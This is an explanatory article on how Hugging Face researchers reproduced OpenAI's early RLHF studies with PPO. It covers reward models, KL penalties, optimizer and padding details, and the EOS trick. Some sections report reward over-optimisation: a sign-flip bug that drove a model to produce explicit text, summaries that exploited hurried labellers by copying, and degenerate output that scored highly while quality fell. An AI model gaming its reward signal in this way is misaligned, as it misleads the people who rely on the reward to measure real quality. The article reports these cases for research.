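# Hugging Face's reproductions of OpenAI's early RLHF results

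## RLHF and the OpenAI results of 2019 and 2020

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward learned from people's choices between outputs. OpenAI researchers published two early studies of it: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), and *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020). Both used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open machine-learning models and code, later reproduced both studies with co-authors elsewhere and documented the coding choices on which the results depend. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a blog post by Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, describes a reimplementation that matches the learning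 curves of OpenAI's 2019 code. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Michael Noukhovitch and four co-authors rebuilt the 2020 summarisation pipeline and showed that quality rose with model size.

### The three steps of RLHF

The 2020 pipeline trains a model to write a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), the short summary that many Reddit users add to a long post. Huang and colleagues give the example of a post by a 22-year-old who has been with a girlfriend for five years, has developed feelings for a friend, has admitted this to the girlfriend and wants the feelings to go away. A language model that has only been pretrained on general text continues the post with repetitive relationship advice instead of summarising it.

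RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers train the pretrained model to predict human-written summaries of such posts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For the example post, an SFT model with 1 billion parameters wrote one sentence about having feelings for a friend and didn't mention the girlfriend.

The next step is the reward model. Labellers read a post with two candidate summaries and pick the better one. Developers then take a copy of the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to score the preferred summary above the rejected one. For one pair the loss is

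loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between scores into a predicted probability that the labeller prefers the chosen summary. A reward model from the 2024 study gives the poster's own summary −1.66 and the SFT model's summary −3.42, a difference of 1.76. If a labeller preferred the poster's own summary, the predicted probability of that choice would be 0.85 and the loss 0.16. If the labeller preferred the other one, the loss would be 1.92, and training would push the two scores the other way. Only differences enter the loss, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues fixed it after training by shifting all scores so that the human-written reference summaries average zero. Both OpenAI papers print the loss without its minus sign, a slip that anyone coding from the text has to correct.

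In the last step the policy, which is the model under training, starts as another copy of the SFT model and writes summaries of posts. The reward model scores them, and PPO changes the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / πSFT(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, and π(y|x) and πSFT(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model assign to that summary. The average log ratio over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the SFT model. The main 2020 runs set β to 0.05, so a summary with a log ratio of 10 loses 0.5 points. The penalty keeps the policy's summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages the policy from giving the same stock answer to every post.

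After PPO, the 1-billion-parameter model's summary of the example post covers the five-year relationship, the new feelings and the poster's distress, and it scores 2.87. Applying the sigmoid to the difference between this score and that of the poster's own summary gives a 99% predicted chance that a labeller would prefer the model's summary. There is little reason to trust this prediction, because PPO trained the model to raise such scores. Both OpenAI studies therefore base their main claims on new human comparisons.

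### How PPO updates the policy

The reward model gives one score for a whole summary, but the policy chooses one token at a time. To work out which tokens to make more likely, PPO uses a value model, which predicts at each token the reward still to come. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. If the value model predicted a total of 1.0 at some point in the summary and the total came to 2.5, the tokens from there on get credit for the difference. The setting in the 2020 study (λ = 0.95) blends this comparison with shorter-range ones, which use the value model's later predictions in place of the final outcome. The KL penalty applies at every token, while the reward model's score is added only at the end.

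Sampling text from a large model is slow, so PPO reuses each batch of summaries for several updates, four passes in both OpenAI studies. After the first update the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the summaries. PPO tracks this with the probability ratio: a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. For each token it maximises

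min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where clipping holds the ratio within a band around 1. The 2024 study sets ε to 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage that had a probability of 0.10 at sampling. Once its probability passes 0.12, the clipped term stops growing and there is nothing to gain from raising it further on this batch. For a token with a negative advantage whose probability has risen to 0.15 by mistake, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the full pressure to lower it remains. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) puts the rule, the change in ratio drops out only "when it would make the objective improve". The result is a pessimistic estimate of progress, which limits how far one batch can move the policy.

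RLHF training keeps up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the SFT model used as a reference, the reward model and the value model. The code must pad, truncate and score text the same way for all of them.

### The 2019 study

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In their simpler tasks, which concerned style, the model received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a corpus of books and wrote the next 24. Labellers from Scale AI saw four continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one or, in a separate task, the most "vividly descriptive" one. Showing four continuations instead of two let labellers compare more options for each excerpt they read. The loss generalises the pairwise formula to four options.

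About 5,000 labels were enough to train a model whose descriptive continuations labellers preferred to those of the untuned GPT-2 in 86% of comparisons, and whose positive ones they preferred in 88%. A model trained on 20,000 labels was only slightly better than the 5,000-label model, winning 53% to 47% on descriptiveness. On these tasks, it did not matter whether labellers judged only the original model's text ("offline") or the policy's changing output during training ("online").

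Summarisation went less well. The model trained on 60,000 labels mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, but they also slightly preferred a baseline that repeats the first three sentences of the post. Copying did help accuracy. When Ziegler and colleagues checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts, they found 26 accurate ones from the copying model and 8 from a supervised model. They still disagreed with the labellers, and wrote in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that the human-written summaries better captured the overall message. They attributed the disagreement to hurried labellers having learned to select whatever was copied. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries,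 the researchers agreed with the labellers 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

The same account describes a bug in which a rewrite of the code flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with both flipped, the text stayed fluent while the model optimised for the worst-rated content. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. The bug is relevant to Hugging Face's later work because it shows that an error in RLHF code can leave the program running and the output fluent, which makes it hard to tell a wrong implementation from a weak method.

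### The 2020 study

Stiennon and colleagues kept the basic method but changed how labels were collected. They sent large batches of pairs to about 80 contractors instead of collecting labels during training, and they trained the contractors, paid them by the hour and supervised them in a shared chat room. On a subset of the pairs, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (guessing gives 50%). The team also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model and gave the value model its own parameters, because in the earlier design it shared a network with the policy and its updates could damage the policy early in training.

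The data came from about 3 million Reddit posts. The team kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, and roughly two thirds of these posts are about relationships. According to the appendix of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the PPO stage used a larger set of 287,790 posts because it needs no reference summaries. The models followed GPT-3's design. The team trained supervised models in four sizes from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and RLHF policies at 1.3 and 6.7 billion.

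The measure was the win rate, the share of posts for which a labeller preferred the model's summary to the one the poster had written. The 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model reached 61%, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. (OpenAI's announcement gives the supervised model 12 billion parameters; the appendix lists 13 billion.) The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model reached about 70%. Part of the RLHF models' advantage came from length, since they had learned to write close to the limit and labellers tended to prefer longer summaries. Length accounted for roughly a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's lead over the supervised model of the same size, and correcting for it lowered the win rate to about 65%. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the larger RLHF model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 23% for the human references.

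Reward models also improved with size. Across seven models ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, doubling the model size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the training data raised it by about 1.1. The evidence that policies improve with size is weaker because it comes from only two model sizes.

The study also recorded over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. As the team trained policies with weaker KL penalties, labellers' preference for the summaries rose at first and then dropped, until the reward model's predictions were the opposite of human judgement. In OpenAI's example, a 28-year-old man asks in a post whether he is too old for gymnastics. One heavily optimised summary of the post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in abuse.

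### What OpenAI released, and the first open attempt

OpenAI published the training code for the 2019 study as *lm-human-preferences*, along with some of the human labels and trained models. The code handles only offline labels, and OpenAI tested it only on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, although the labels came from runs of the 774-million-parameter model. OpenAI has since archived the code with a warning that a change of storage provider may have broken it. By 2023 part of the data was corrupt or missing. The code also depends on an old version of TensorFlow, and Hugging Face could run it only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs.

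The repository for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) includes the filtered Reddit data, the human comparisons and 1.3-billion-parameter models. Its instructions cover generating and scoring summaries with those models, but not training them. OpenAI did not release the 6.7-billion-parameter policy that achieved the best win rate. An outside team therefore had finished models at one size, a paper with an appendix of settings, and the older code for a related but different system. Some of the settings came from searches that take a lot of compute to repeat. OpenAI tried at least seven learning rates for each supervised and reward model, trained reward models from 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model then took about 320 GPU-days.

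The data also needed interpretation. OpenAI reports 64,832 comparisons, but the training split that outside teams downloaded holds 92,858, and Huang and colleagues found little documentation of its batches. They still chose to reproduce this study rather than OpenAI's later work on general instruction-following, because summaries are short, which makes training runs faster, and because a bad summary is much easier to recognise than a bad answer to an arbitrary request.

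Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) had already tried to reproduce the summarisation study. Their paper, *trlX*, presented an open library for RLHF on models that can exceed 70 billion parameters, and described its examples, including this one, as the "first known open-source replications" of several well-known RLHF models. They fine-tuned models from 440 million to 20 billion parameters on the Reddit data, trained reward models, and used the best of these, based on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, to train policies of every size with PPO. At 6 and 20 billion parameters, human annotators preferred the PPO model's summaries to those of the SFT model of the same size more than 70% of the time. ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with the reference summary, fell slightly after PPO, as it had at OpenAI.

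They departed from OpenAI's recipe by training only eight layers of each policy, setting the KL coefficient to 0.005, a tenth of OpenAI's value, and dividing rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. They found results particularly sensitive to this reward scaling, the batch size and the learning rate. In *Implementing RLHF*, an earlier Weights & Biases tutorial on the library, the developers had instead subtracted from each score the score of the human summary for the same post, whereas OpenAI had subtracted the same constant from every score.

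The trlX results are good evidence that PPO improves summaries outside OpenAI's code, but weaker evidence for the 2020 study's claim about scale. OpenAI compared every model with the same human-written summaries, while the trlX annotators compared each PPO model with an SFT model of the same size. A 70% preference at 20 billion parameters and a 70% preference at 6 billion can therefore reflect quite different levels of quality, and neither figure is comparable with OpenAI's 61% and 70%.

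## 2023: matching the learning curves of OpenAI's first RLHF code

Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra started with the 2019 code, which they considered well tested despite its age. They followed the approach of *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a blog post in which Huang, Dossa and colleagues had rebuilt OpenAI's PPO code for games and simulated robots.

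### The 37-details post

Researchers already knew that PPO depends on choices that appear in code but rarely in papers. *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested which of these choices matter and found that they account for most of PPO's advantage over an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization. The 2022 post instead describes copying all of them and checking that the results came out the same.

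OpenAI had revised its PPO code several times, so the first difficulty was deciding which version to copy. Reported scores on the Atari game Breakout were about 275 for the original version, 114 for a 2018 revision and 409 for the last version, from January 2020. Huang, Dossa and colleagues chose the last one and listed 37 details: 13 that apply to every task, 9 for Atari games, 9 for robotics, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for actions that have several parts. For each of the specialised groups, they compared their code with OpenAI's in three environments, with three random seeds in each. They also copied behaviour they thought was wrong. For example, when a time limit cuts a game short, OpenAI's code leaves out the reward the player could still have earned, and so does theirs.

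One of the 37 details is a small constant called epsilon in Adam, the optimizer that uses gradients to update the model's weights. OpenAI's PPO code hard-codes it as 10⁻⁵, a value the PPO paper does not mention.

### Running the old code and matching it

Huang and colleagues first had to run OpenAI's RLHF code to get learning curves to compare against. The code can't process a large batch in smaller pieces one after another, so it has to spread each batch over eight GPUs. It ran out of memory on 16-gigabyte V100 GPUs, and its version of TensorFlow doesn't work on the newer A100s. That left only a machine with 32-gigabyte V100s, which only Amazon offered, at about $31 an hour. Some of OpenAI's datasets were lost or corrupted, so the team replaced them with similar ones from Hugging Face and noted that this might have affected performance.

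They then wrote new code in PyTorch, now the more common framework, and later presented a version in the JAX framework. According to the study's code repository, *lm-human-preference-details*, the PyTorch version used the same settings and the same starting model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with ten seeds each for the sentiment and descriptiveness tasks. The team's public *Regression Report* compares the two programs on 17 metrics, including the reward model's score, the KL divergence, the penalty coefficient β, the value model's error and the share of tokens that PPO clips, and the curves nearly coincide.

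The match is good evidence that the new code does what OpenAI's code does on these two tasks with this model. Two different programs can reach the same score, but they are much less likely to agree by accident on 17 quantities over about 2,000 batches. An error in the KL penalty, for instance, would probably show in the KL, in β and in the total reward. The match doesn't show that each copied detail matters, because the team did not remove them one at a time. It also can't reveal mistakes that both programs share. Huang and colleagues suspected one in OpenAI's code, where every GPU process has its own seed for sampling but all of them shuffle the data with the same seed. Nor does the match test the human preference results of Ziegler and colleagues, because no person judged the new models' text. Those results also came from a model six times larger.

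Averaging over seeds can also hide unusual runs. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about reinforcement learning in general, and adds that authors rarely publish the complete data behind their curves. The 2023 study's runs are stored under the same public project as that benchmark, so other researchers can inspect the run for each seed and read the texts it produced.

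### Padding, temperature and scores

The 2023 post lists 20 numbered details and discusses the Adam optimizer separately. Some details are ordinary settings, such as switching off dropout (the random disabling of parts of a network during training). With others, a reasonable programmer using a modern library would get a different result from OpenAI's without seeing an error message.

Padding is one of these. The code brings short inputs to a fixed length with a filler token that the model should ignore. But a language model also receives each token's position, and if the filler is counted, the real text after it gets positions that are too high. OpenAI's code leaves the filler out of the count. For one real token, two padding tokens and three more real tokens, it assigns positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the real tokens are numbered 0 to 3. Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's numbers by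 putting the padding on the left and passing the positions explicitly. During text generation they had to stop passing positions, because Hugging Face's library already corrects them at that stage, and generation collapsed when they passed their own. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, includes this kind of incorrect masking among the silent mistakes that he considers the hardest bugs in such training.

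The sampling temperature is easier to overlook. A language model produces a raw number, or logit, for each possible next token, and the code converts these into probabilities. Both tasks use a temperature of 0.7, so the code first divides the logits by 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, the division raises the first one's probability from 0.73 to 0.81. The training code must do the same division when it later computes the probability of the sampled text. Otherwise, PPO uses probabilities from a distribution that the policy did not sample from. When Huang and colleagues left out this division in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

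OpenAI's code also puts the reward model's scores on a fixed scale. It generates continuations with the pretrained model, scores them, and computes a gain g and a bias b:

g = 1 / σ, b = −g × μ, normalised score = g × score + b

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores. If the raw scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, then g is 0.5, b is −1.5, and a raw score of 5 becomes 1. The code does this once before training the reward model and again afterwards. In the same part of the code, Huang and colleagues found a misprint in the 2020 paper, which leaves out a square root in the scale of the reward model's initial output weights.

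The policy always writes 24 tokens, continuing even after an EOS token, which marks the end of a text. Hugging Face's library stops there by default, so the team had to turn this off. The code cuts the text at the first full stop from token 16 onwards and scores what remains. If there is no full stop between tokens 16 and 24, it replaces the reward model's score with −1. Because scores are normalised, this is one standard deviation below the average continuation of the pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues described the full stop as a crude stand-in for the end of a sentence, meant to make the labellers' work easier. The post calls this step "rejection sampling", but that name fits only the texts OpenAI showed to labellers, because during PPO the policy receives the low score and does not get another try. The 2024 study applies a similar penalty to summaries without an EOS token.

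### The KL penalty, token by token

Huang and colleagues illustrate the KL penalty with the phrase "usually, he would". The first word is the prompt, and the remaining three tokens are the policy's response. The table below uses their log probabilities before and after a possible update, their example score of 0.4, and the initial β of 0.15.

| | "," | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, reference model | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 |
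| Log probability, updated policy | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 |
| Difference (log ratio) | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 |
| −β × log ratio | 0.0497 | 0.0064 | −0.0953 |
| Reward, with the score on the last token | 0.0497 | 0.0064 | 0.3047 |

The update raised the probability of "would" from 2.1% to 3.9%, so the policy receives a penalty at that token. It receives a small bonus at the other two tokens, to which it assigns lower probabilities than the reference model does. The three rewards add up to 0.361, slightly less than the score of 0.4.

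The formula in the post has the wrong sign. It adds β times the log ratio, which would give a total of 0.439 and reward the policy for drifting. The code has to subtract this term, as the formula of Ziegler and colleagues does. OpenAI's code does subtract it. In its logs, a text with a score of 1.86 and a KL of 7.88 has a total reward of 0.68, which equals 1.86 − 0.15 × 7.88.

β doesn't stay at 0.15. Ziegler and colleagues had noticed that runs with the same β but different seeds could end at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. They therefore chose a target for the KL and let the code adjust β after each batch:

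e = clip(KL / target − 1, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β × (1 + e × n / 10,000)

where n is the number of texts in the batch. With a target of 6 and a measured KL of 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the clipping reduces to 0.2. A batch of 1,024 texts then raises β by about 2%, from 0.150 to 0.153, and it would take some 35 such batches in a row to double it. The post describes this KL as a comparison with the previous policy, but the formula in the 2019 paper compares the policy with the original model. The paper also reports a target of 10 for the sentiment task, whereas the 2023 study used 6 for both tasks.

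Developers have since largely dropped the adaptive coefficient. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of his course that TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models after pretraining, has deleted its version, and that developers now mostly use a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term.

After adding up the rewards, OpenAI's code "whitens" them, which means rescaling a batch of numbers to unit variance:

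whitened value = (value − mean) / √(variance + 10⁻⁸)

The code leaves the whitened advantages with a mean of zero, but it adds the original mean back to the whitened rewards to preserve their average level. A setting called shift_mean controls this. The code restores the mean when shift_mean is false, which contradicts the post's explanation. TensorFlow computes variance by dividing by the number of values, while PyTorch by default divides by one less. For nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, whitening with the mean restored turns the lowest one into 0.05 in TensorFlow and 0.14 in PyTorch. The difference is very small in a large batch, but it makes it harder to match two programs number by number.

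### The Adam discrepancy

The most important difference was in the optimizer. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v). It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. Adam also adds epsilon (ε) to the denominator to keep it away from zero. When gradients are about as small as ε, adding ε also makes the updates much smaller, as NVIDIA's *Epsilon ϵ in Adam optimizer* illustrates.

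Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them by a factor that depends on the step number t. PyTorch corrects v before adding ε, and TensorFlow adds ε to the uncorrected value. Written in the same form, with α as the learning rate and β₁ and β₂ as the decay rates of the two averages, the updates are:

PyTorch: α × [m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)] × √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (√v + ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ))

TensorFlow: α × [m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)] × √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (√v + ε)

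PyTorch's effective epsilon is thus ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ) at step t, while TensorFlow's stays at ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and β₂ = 0.999, PyTorch's is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ at the first step, roughly a thirtieth of TensorFlow's, and rises to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ after 100 steps and 8 × 10⁻⁶ after 1,000. For a weight whose first gradient is 10⁻⁵, PyTorch's first update is about 16 times as large as TensorFlow's.

Neither version is a bug. *Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization* gives both forms, and TensorFlow's documentation states which one it uses. PyTorch once used the same form as TensorFlow, as code quoted in the forum thread *Adam implementation* shows. A contributor later replaced it in a change whose title calls it a "minor fix". The same training script can therefore behave differently under old and new versions of PyTorch.

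To isolate the effect, Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code and trained on exactly these data with different optimizers. One was a custom Adam that they wrote in PyTorch using TensorFlow's formula. After two passes the results were:

| | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | Custom Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the policy before the update | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
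| Share of tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy moved more than six times as far, measured by KL divergence, and PPO clipped tokens 4.4 times as often. The custom version of Adam restored the match almost completely. This is much stronger evidence about a single detail than the learning curves are, because the data were identical.

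In full training runs, the effect depended on the model. With the small GPT-2, both optimizers performed roughly the same. With GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters), PyTorch's Adam caused large spikes in the score and the KL, especially on the sentiment task. In one seed the KL reached 17.5, nearly three times the target, which Huang and colleagues read as a sign of over-optimisation. They concluded that larger models are affected more, though this rests on two sizes from one model family. A team that checked its reproduction only by comparing final performance on the small GPT-2 could have missed the discrepancy and run into it after scaling up.

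### The summarisation runs that failed

The 2023 study leaves out summarisation, the harder half of the 2019 work. Huang and colleagues did run OpenAI's own code on Reddit posts, but each run took almost four days, with the GPUs about 30% busy, and cost nearly $3,000 at Amazon's price. Training was also brittle. The reward went up, but the model did not become the "smart copier" that Ziegler and colleagues had described.

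The ICLR 2024 version of the post shows some of the results. In one Reddit post, a pregnant woman asks whether she should delete unsupportive relatives from Facebook. The model's summary repeats "We're dating now" until it runs out of space, and the reward model gives it a score of 2.09. The KL of 19.45 lowers the total only to 1.50, because the coefficient for this task was 0.03. Another summary comments briefly on a card game and then, after an EOS token, continues with an unrelated news story about a jailed family. Huang and colleagues concluded that the model was overfitting in some way but did not find the cause.

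These failures are not evidence against the new code, which was not involved. They are not a fair test of the 2019 result either, because the public code is limited to the smallest GPT-2 and offline labels, while the copying model was larger and learned from online labels.

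## 2024: rebuilding the TL;DR pipeline, and later tests of its details

OpenAI had not released the training code for its summarisation study. Huang and colleagues listed 25 details, taking some from OpenAI's papers and other code it had released, testing others in their own runs, and inferring the rest from the behaviour of OpenAI's finished model, often with the words "we suspect". They trained versions of Pythia, a family of openly released language models from the research group EleutherAI, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size.

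### Posts, summaries and special tokens

The pipeline handles long posts the way OpenAI's code does. It puts each post into a template with the subreddit, the title, the text and a closing "TL;DR:", and allows 512 tokens. If the result is too long, the code deletes everything after the last line break in the post. This shortens one post, about a man who says "I love you" at the wrong moment, from 519 tokens to 449, but it removes the paragraph saying that the woman got up and left. A cut at exactly 512 tokens would have kept more text but could have left half a sentence before "TL;DR:".

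Every summary in the training data ends with an EOS token, followed by padding up to a common length. Many programmers use the EOS token itself as padding. Huang and colleagues advise against this because it can produce a model that never stops writing:

1. During supervised fine-tuning, the code leaves padding out of the loss, and it recognises padding by its token number.
2. In Pythia's vocabulary the EOS token has the number 0. If padding also has the number 0, the code leaves out the real EOS token at the end of the summary as well.
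3. The model gets training on every word of the summary but none on the decision to stop, so nothing raises the probability of EOS after a complete summary.
4. When the model generates text, it continues past the natural end until it reaches the length limit.

They therefore gave padding its own token. They base this advice on reasoning and on seeing their trained models learn to stop, rather than on a comparison run with merged tokens. They also suspect that the choice of EOS token matters little as long as some special token ends every summary. Merging the padding and EOS tokens would cause a second error in the reward model. Its code finds the end of a summary by taking the position before the first padding token, so it would read the score at the last word or punctuation mark instead of at the EOS token.

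The human comparisons are more varied than the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Summaries in the fine-tuning set have at most 53 tokens (48 with OpenAI's tokenizer), while those in the comparisons have up to 169. Huang and colleagues also counted 47 different pairings of summary sources in the training split, two of which, both involving the same early supervised model, make up 37% of the data. The validation split has 241 pairings, including some with pretrained models that had no fine-tuning and some with heavily optimised policies. Validation accuracy therefore measures how well a reward model generalises to unfamiliar kinds of summary. It also varies by batch. The 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 51% of the comparisons in one batch and 77% in another.

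### One learning rate and no dropout

For simplicity, the 2024 study uses a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the SFT model, the reward model and PPO at all three model sizes, instead of repeating OpenAI's learning-rate searches. The completed runs show that this rate can work, but not that it is the best value. Adam's epsilon is 10⁻⁵ throughout, as in OpenAI's older code.

The number of passes over the training posts is also partly a guess. OpenAI trained its policies on a million sampled summaries, but the fine-tuning set has only 116,722 posts. Huang and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had reused these posts, so they did too, making about 8.6 passes and reshuffling after each. But the appendix to OpenAI's paper gives 287,790 posts for this stage, which would mean only about 3.5 passes. The new policies were therefore probably trained on each post more often than OpenAI's were.

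The team switched off dropout, following OpenAI's 2019 settings. With dropout on, the same weights give slightly different probabilities each time the network processes a text, and PPO's probability ratio mixes this noise with real changes to the policy. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it and 0.13 in the training pass, when dropout disabled different parts of the network. The ratio is then 1.3 before any update, when it should be exactly 1. With a clipping range of 0.2 and a positive advantage, this exceeds the limit of 1.2, so the token contributes nothing to the policy update. Dropout makes the KL penalty noisy for the same reason.

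The study did not test PPO with dropout enabled, but the argument does not depend on the task. A related problem has since appeared in large training systems that use one program to generate text quickly and another to train the model, because the two programs compute slightly different probabilities. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models of up to 397 billion parameters and discard a whole response if the two probabilities for any token differ too much.

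### A score only at the end of the text

The reward model produces a number at every token, but the code uses only the one at the EOS token, both in training and in PPO. Huang and colleagues took this from OpenAI's design and then looked at the numbers that the code normally ignores. For a summary that begins "Been with GF for 5" and ends "leave me alone?", a 1-billion-parameter reward model gives these values:

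| with | GF | for | … | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.85 | −4.99 | −7.04 | … | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Reward scores at positions before the EOS token were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model examined. The loss never uses these positions, so training doesn't make their scores meaningful, and code that reads the score one or two tokens early gets a plausible number with no error message. Whether padding goes on the left or the right hardly matters if the code masks it properly. For the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, the average score differed by only 0.0005.

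Like OpenAI, the team then adjusted the bias of the reward model's output layer so that the reference summaries had an average score of zero. A positive score therefore means that a summary scored higher than the average reference summary. Unlike the normalisation in the 2019 code, this step does not change the spread of the scores.

### The EOS trick

The summaries of OpenAI's released model always end with an EOS token and stay below 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues explain this with a procedure they call the "EOS trick". As in the 2019 code, the policy always generates a fixed number of tokens, 53 in their version, and the code then replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding. They cite OpenAI's code for these steps, but they only suspect that a final step gives summaries without an EOS token a score of −1 instead of the reward model's output, as the 2019 study did for texts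 without a full stop.

The trick gives unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1, because the reward model never learned to score text without an EOS token, and is meant to make the policy finish within the length limit. But the published examples suggest that −1 is not always a penalty. The 1-billion-parameter SFT model's finished summary of the post about feelings for a friend scores −3.4, so the policy would have received 2.4 points more by continuing to the limit without finishing. Of the 11 finished SFT summaries with legible scores in the study's examples, 5 score below −1, although 3 of these 5 are for the same post. The reward model gives the pretrained models' unfinished texts scores between −5 and −9, so replacing those scores with −1 would raise them.

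The value of −1 made more sense in 2019, when the code scaled scores to a standard deviation of 1. In the 2024 study, the standard deviation of scores on the validation data was between 1.4 and 1.9, depending on model size. The flaw seems to have done little harm, probably because the SFT models already finished most summaries. By the end of training, finished summaries in the examples scored between 1.3 and 5.5, well above −1.

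Later teams chose a much lower number. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained 13-billion-parameter chat models and gave truncated answers a reward such as −10. They compared their code with four other open PPO implementations, none of which used the trick. The Tülu 3 team, which released a family of open language models in 2024, also used −10. When they trained on mathematics and precise instructions, a program gave each correct answer 10 points and each wrong one 0, so an unfinished answer was always the worst outcome. Neither team reports comparing −10 with −1, but −10 is below every score in the 2024 study's examples.

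### Starting the value model from the reward model

The 2024 study follows OpenAI in starting PPO's value model as a copy of the reward model. It cites earlier work in support but does not test an alternative. The reward model has already been trained to score summaries, so its copy should be useful sooner than a model with a random output layer. But the scores in the table above show that the copy initially predicts about −5 in the middle of a summary that will earn 0.65.

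The effect on the advantage follows from PPO's formula:

advantage at token t = δ(t) + λ δ(t+1) + λ² δ(t+2) + …

δ(t) = reward at t + value after t − value before t

Suppose the value model starts with the numbers in the table and the KL penalty is zero, as it is before the first update. For the EOS token, δ is 0.65 − 0.24 = 0.41. For the question mark, δ is 0.24 − (−1.83) = 2.07, and with λ = 0.95 the advantage is 2.07 + 0.95 × 0.41 = 2.46. The same calculation gives 4.44 for "alone" and 4.91 for "me". All four advantages are positive and larger for earlier tokens, although nothing about the words explains the difference. If the value model had predicted 0.65 for every token, the advantages would have been zero.

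In a task with summaries of about 30 tokens, training can correct this quickly. Nikulkov (2026) found in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that a value model copied from an ordinary reward model needed 20 to 30 PPO steps to become accurate. If the same were true of the 2024 study, which had about 1,950 batches, its value model would have been inaccurate for less than 2% of training.

### Shrinking answers in long reasoning

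The same starting point made training fail when models had to solve difficult problems with thousands of tokens of reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied PPO to a 32-billion-parameter model at ByteDance. A program scored each answer 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell.

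Yuan and colleagues traced this to two common practices, citing the 2024 study as an example of them. One is the copied value model. They plotted advantages against token position and found, as in the example above, that PPO favoured earlier tokens more, regardless of their content. They argue that this pushed the model towards short answers. The other is using λ = 0.95 to train the value model. The final reward then loses 5% of its weight with every token it is passed back through. At the first token of a 30-token summary, 23% of the weight is left, but after 100 tokens only 0.6% is left, and after thousands practically none. The value model's early predictions then depend almost entirely on its own later predictions, which are wrong at the start of training.

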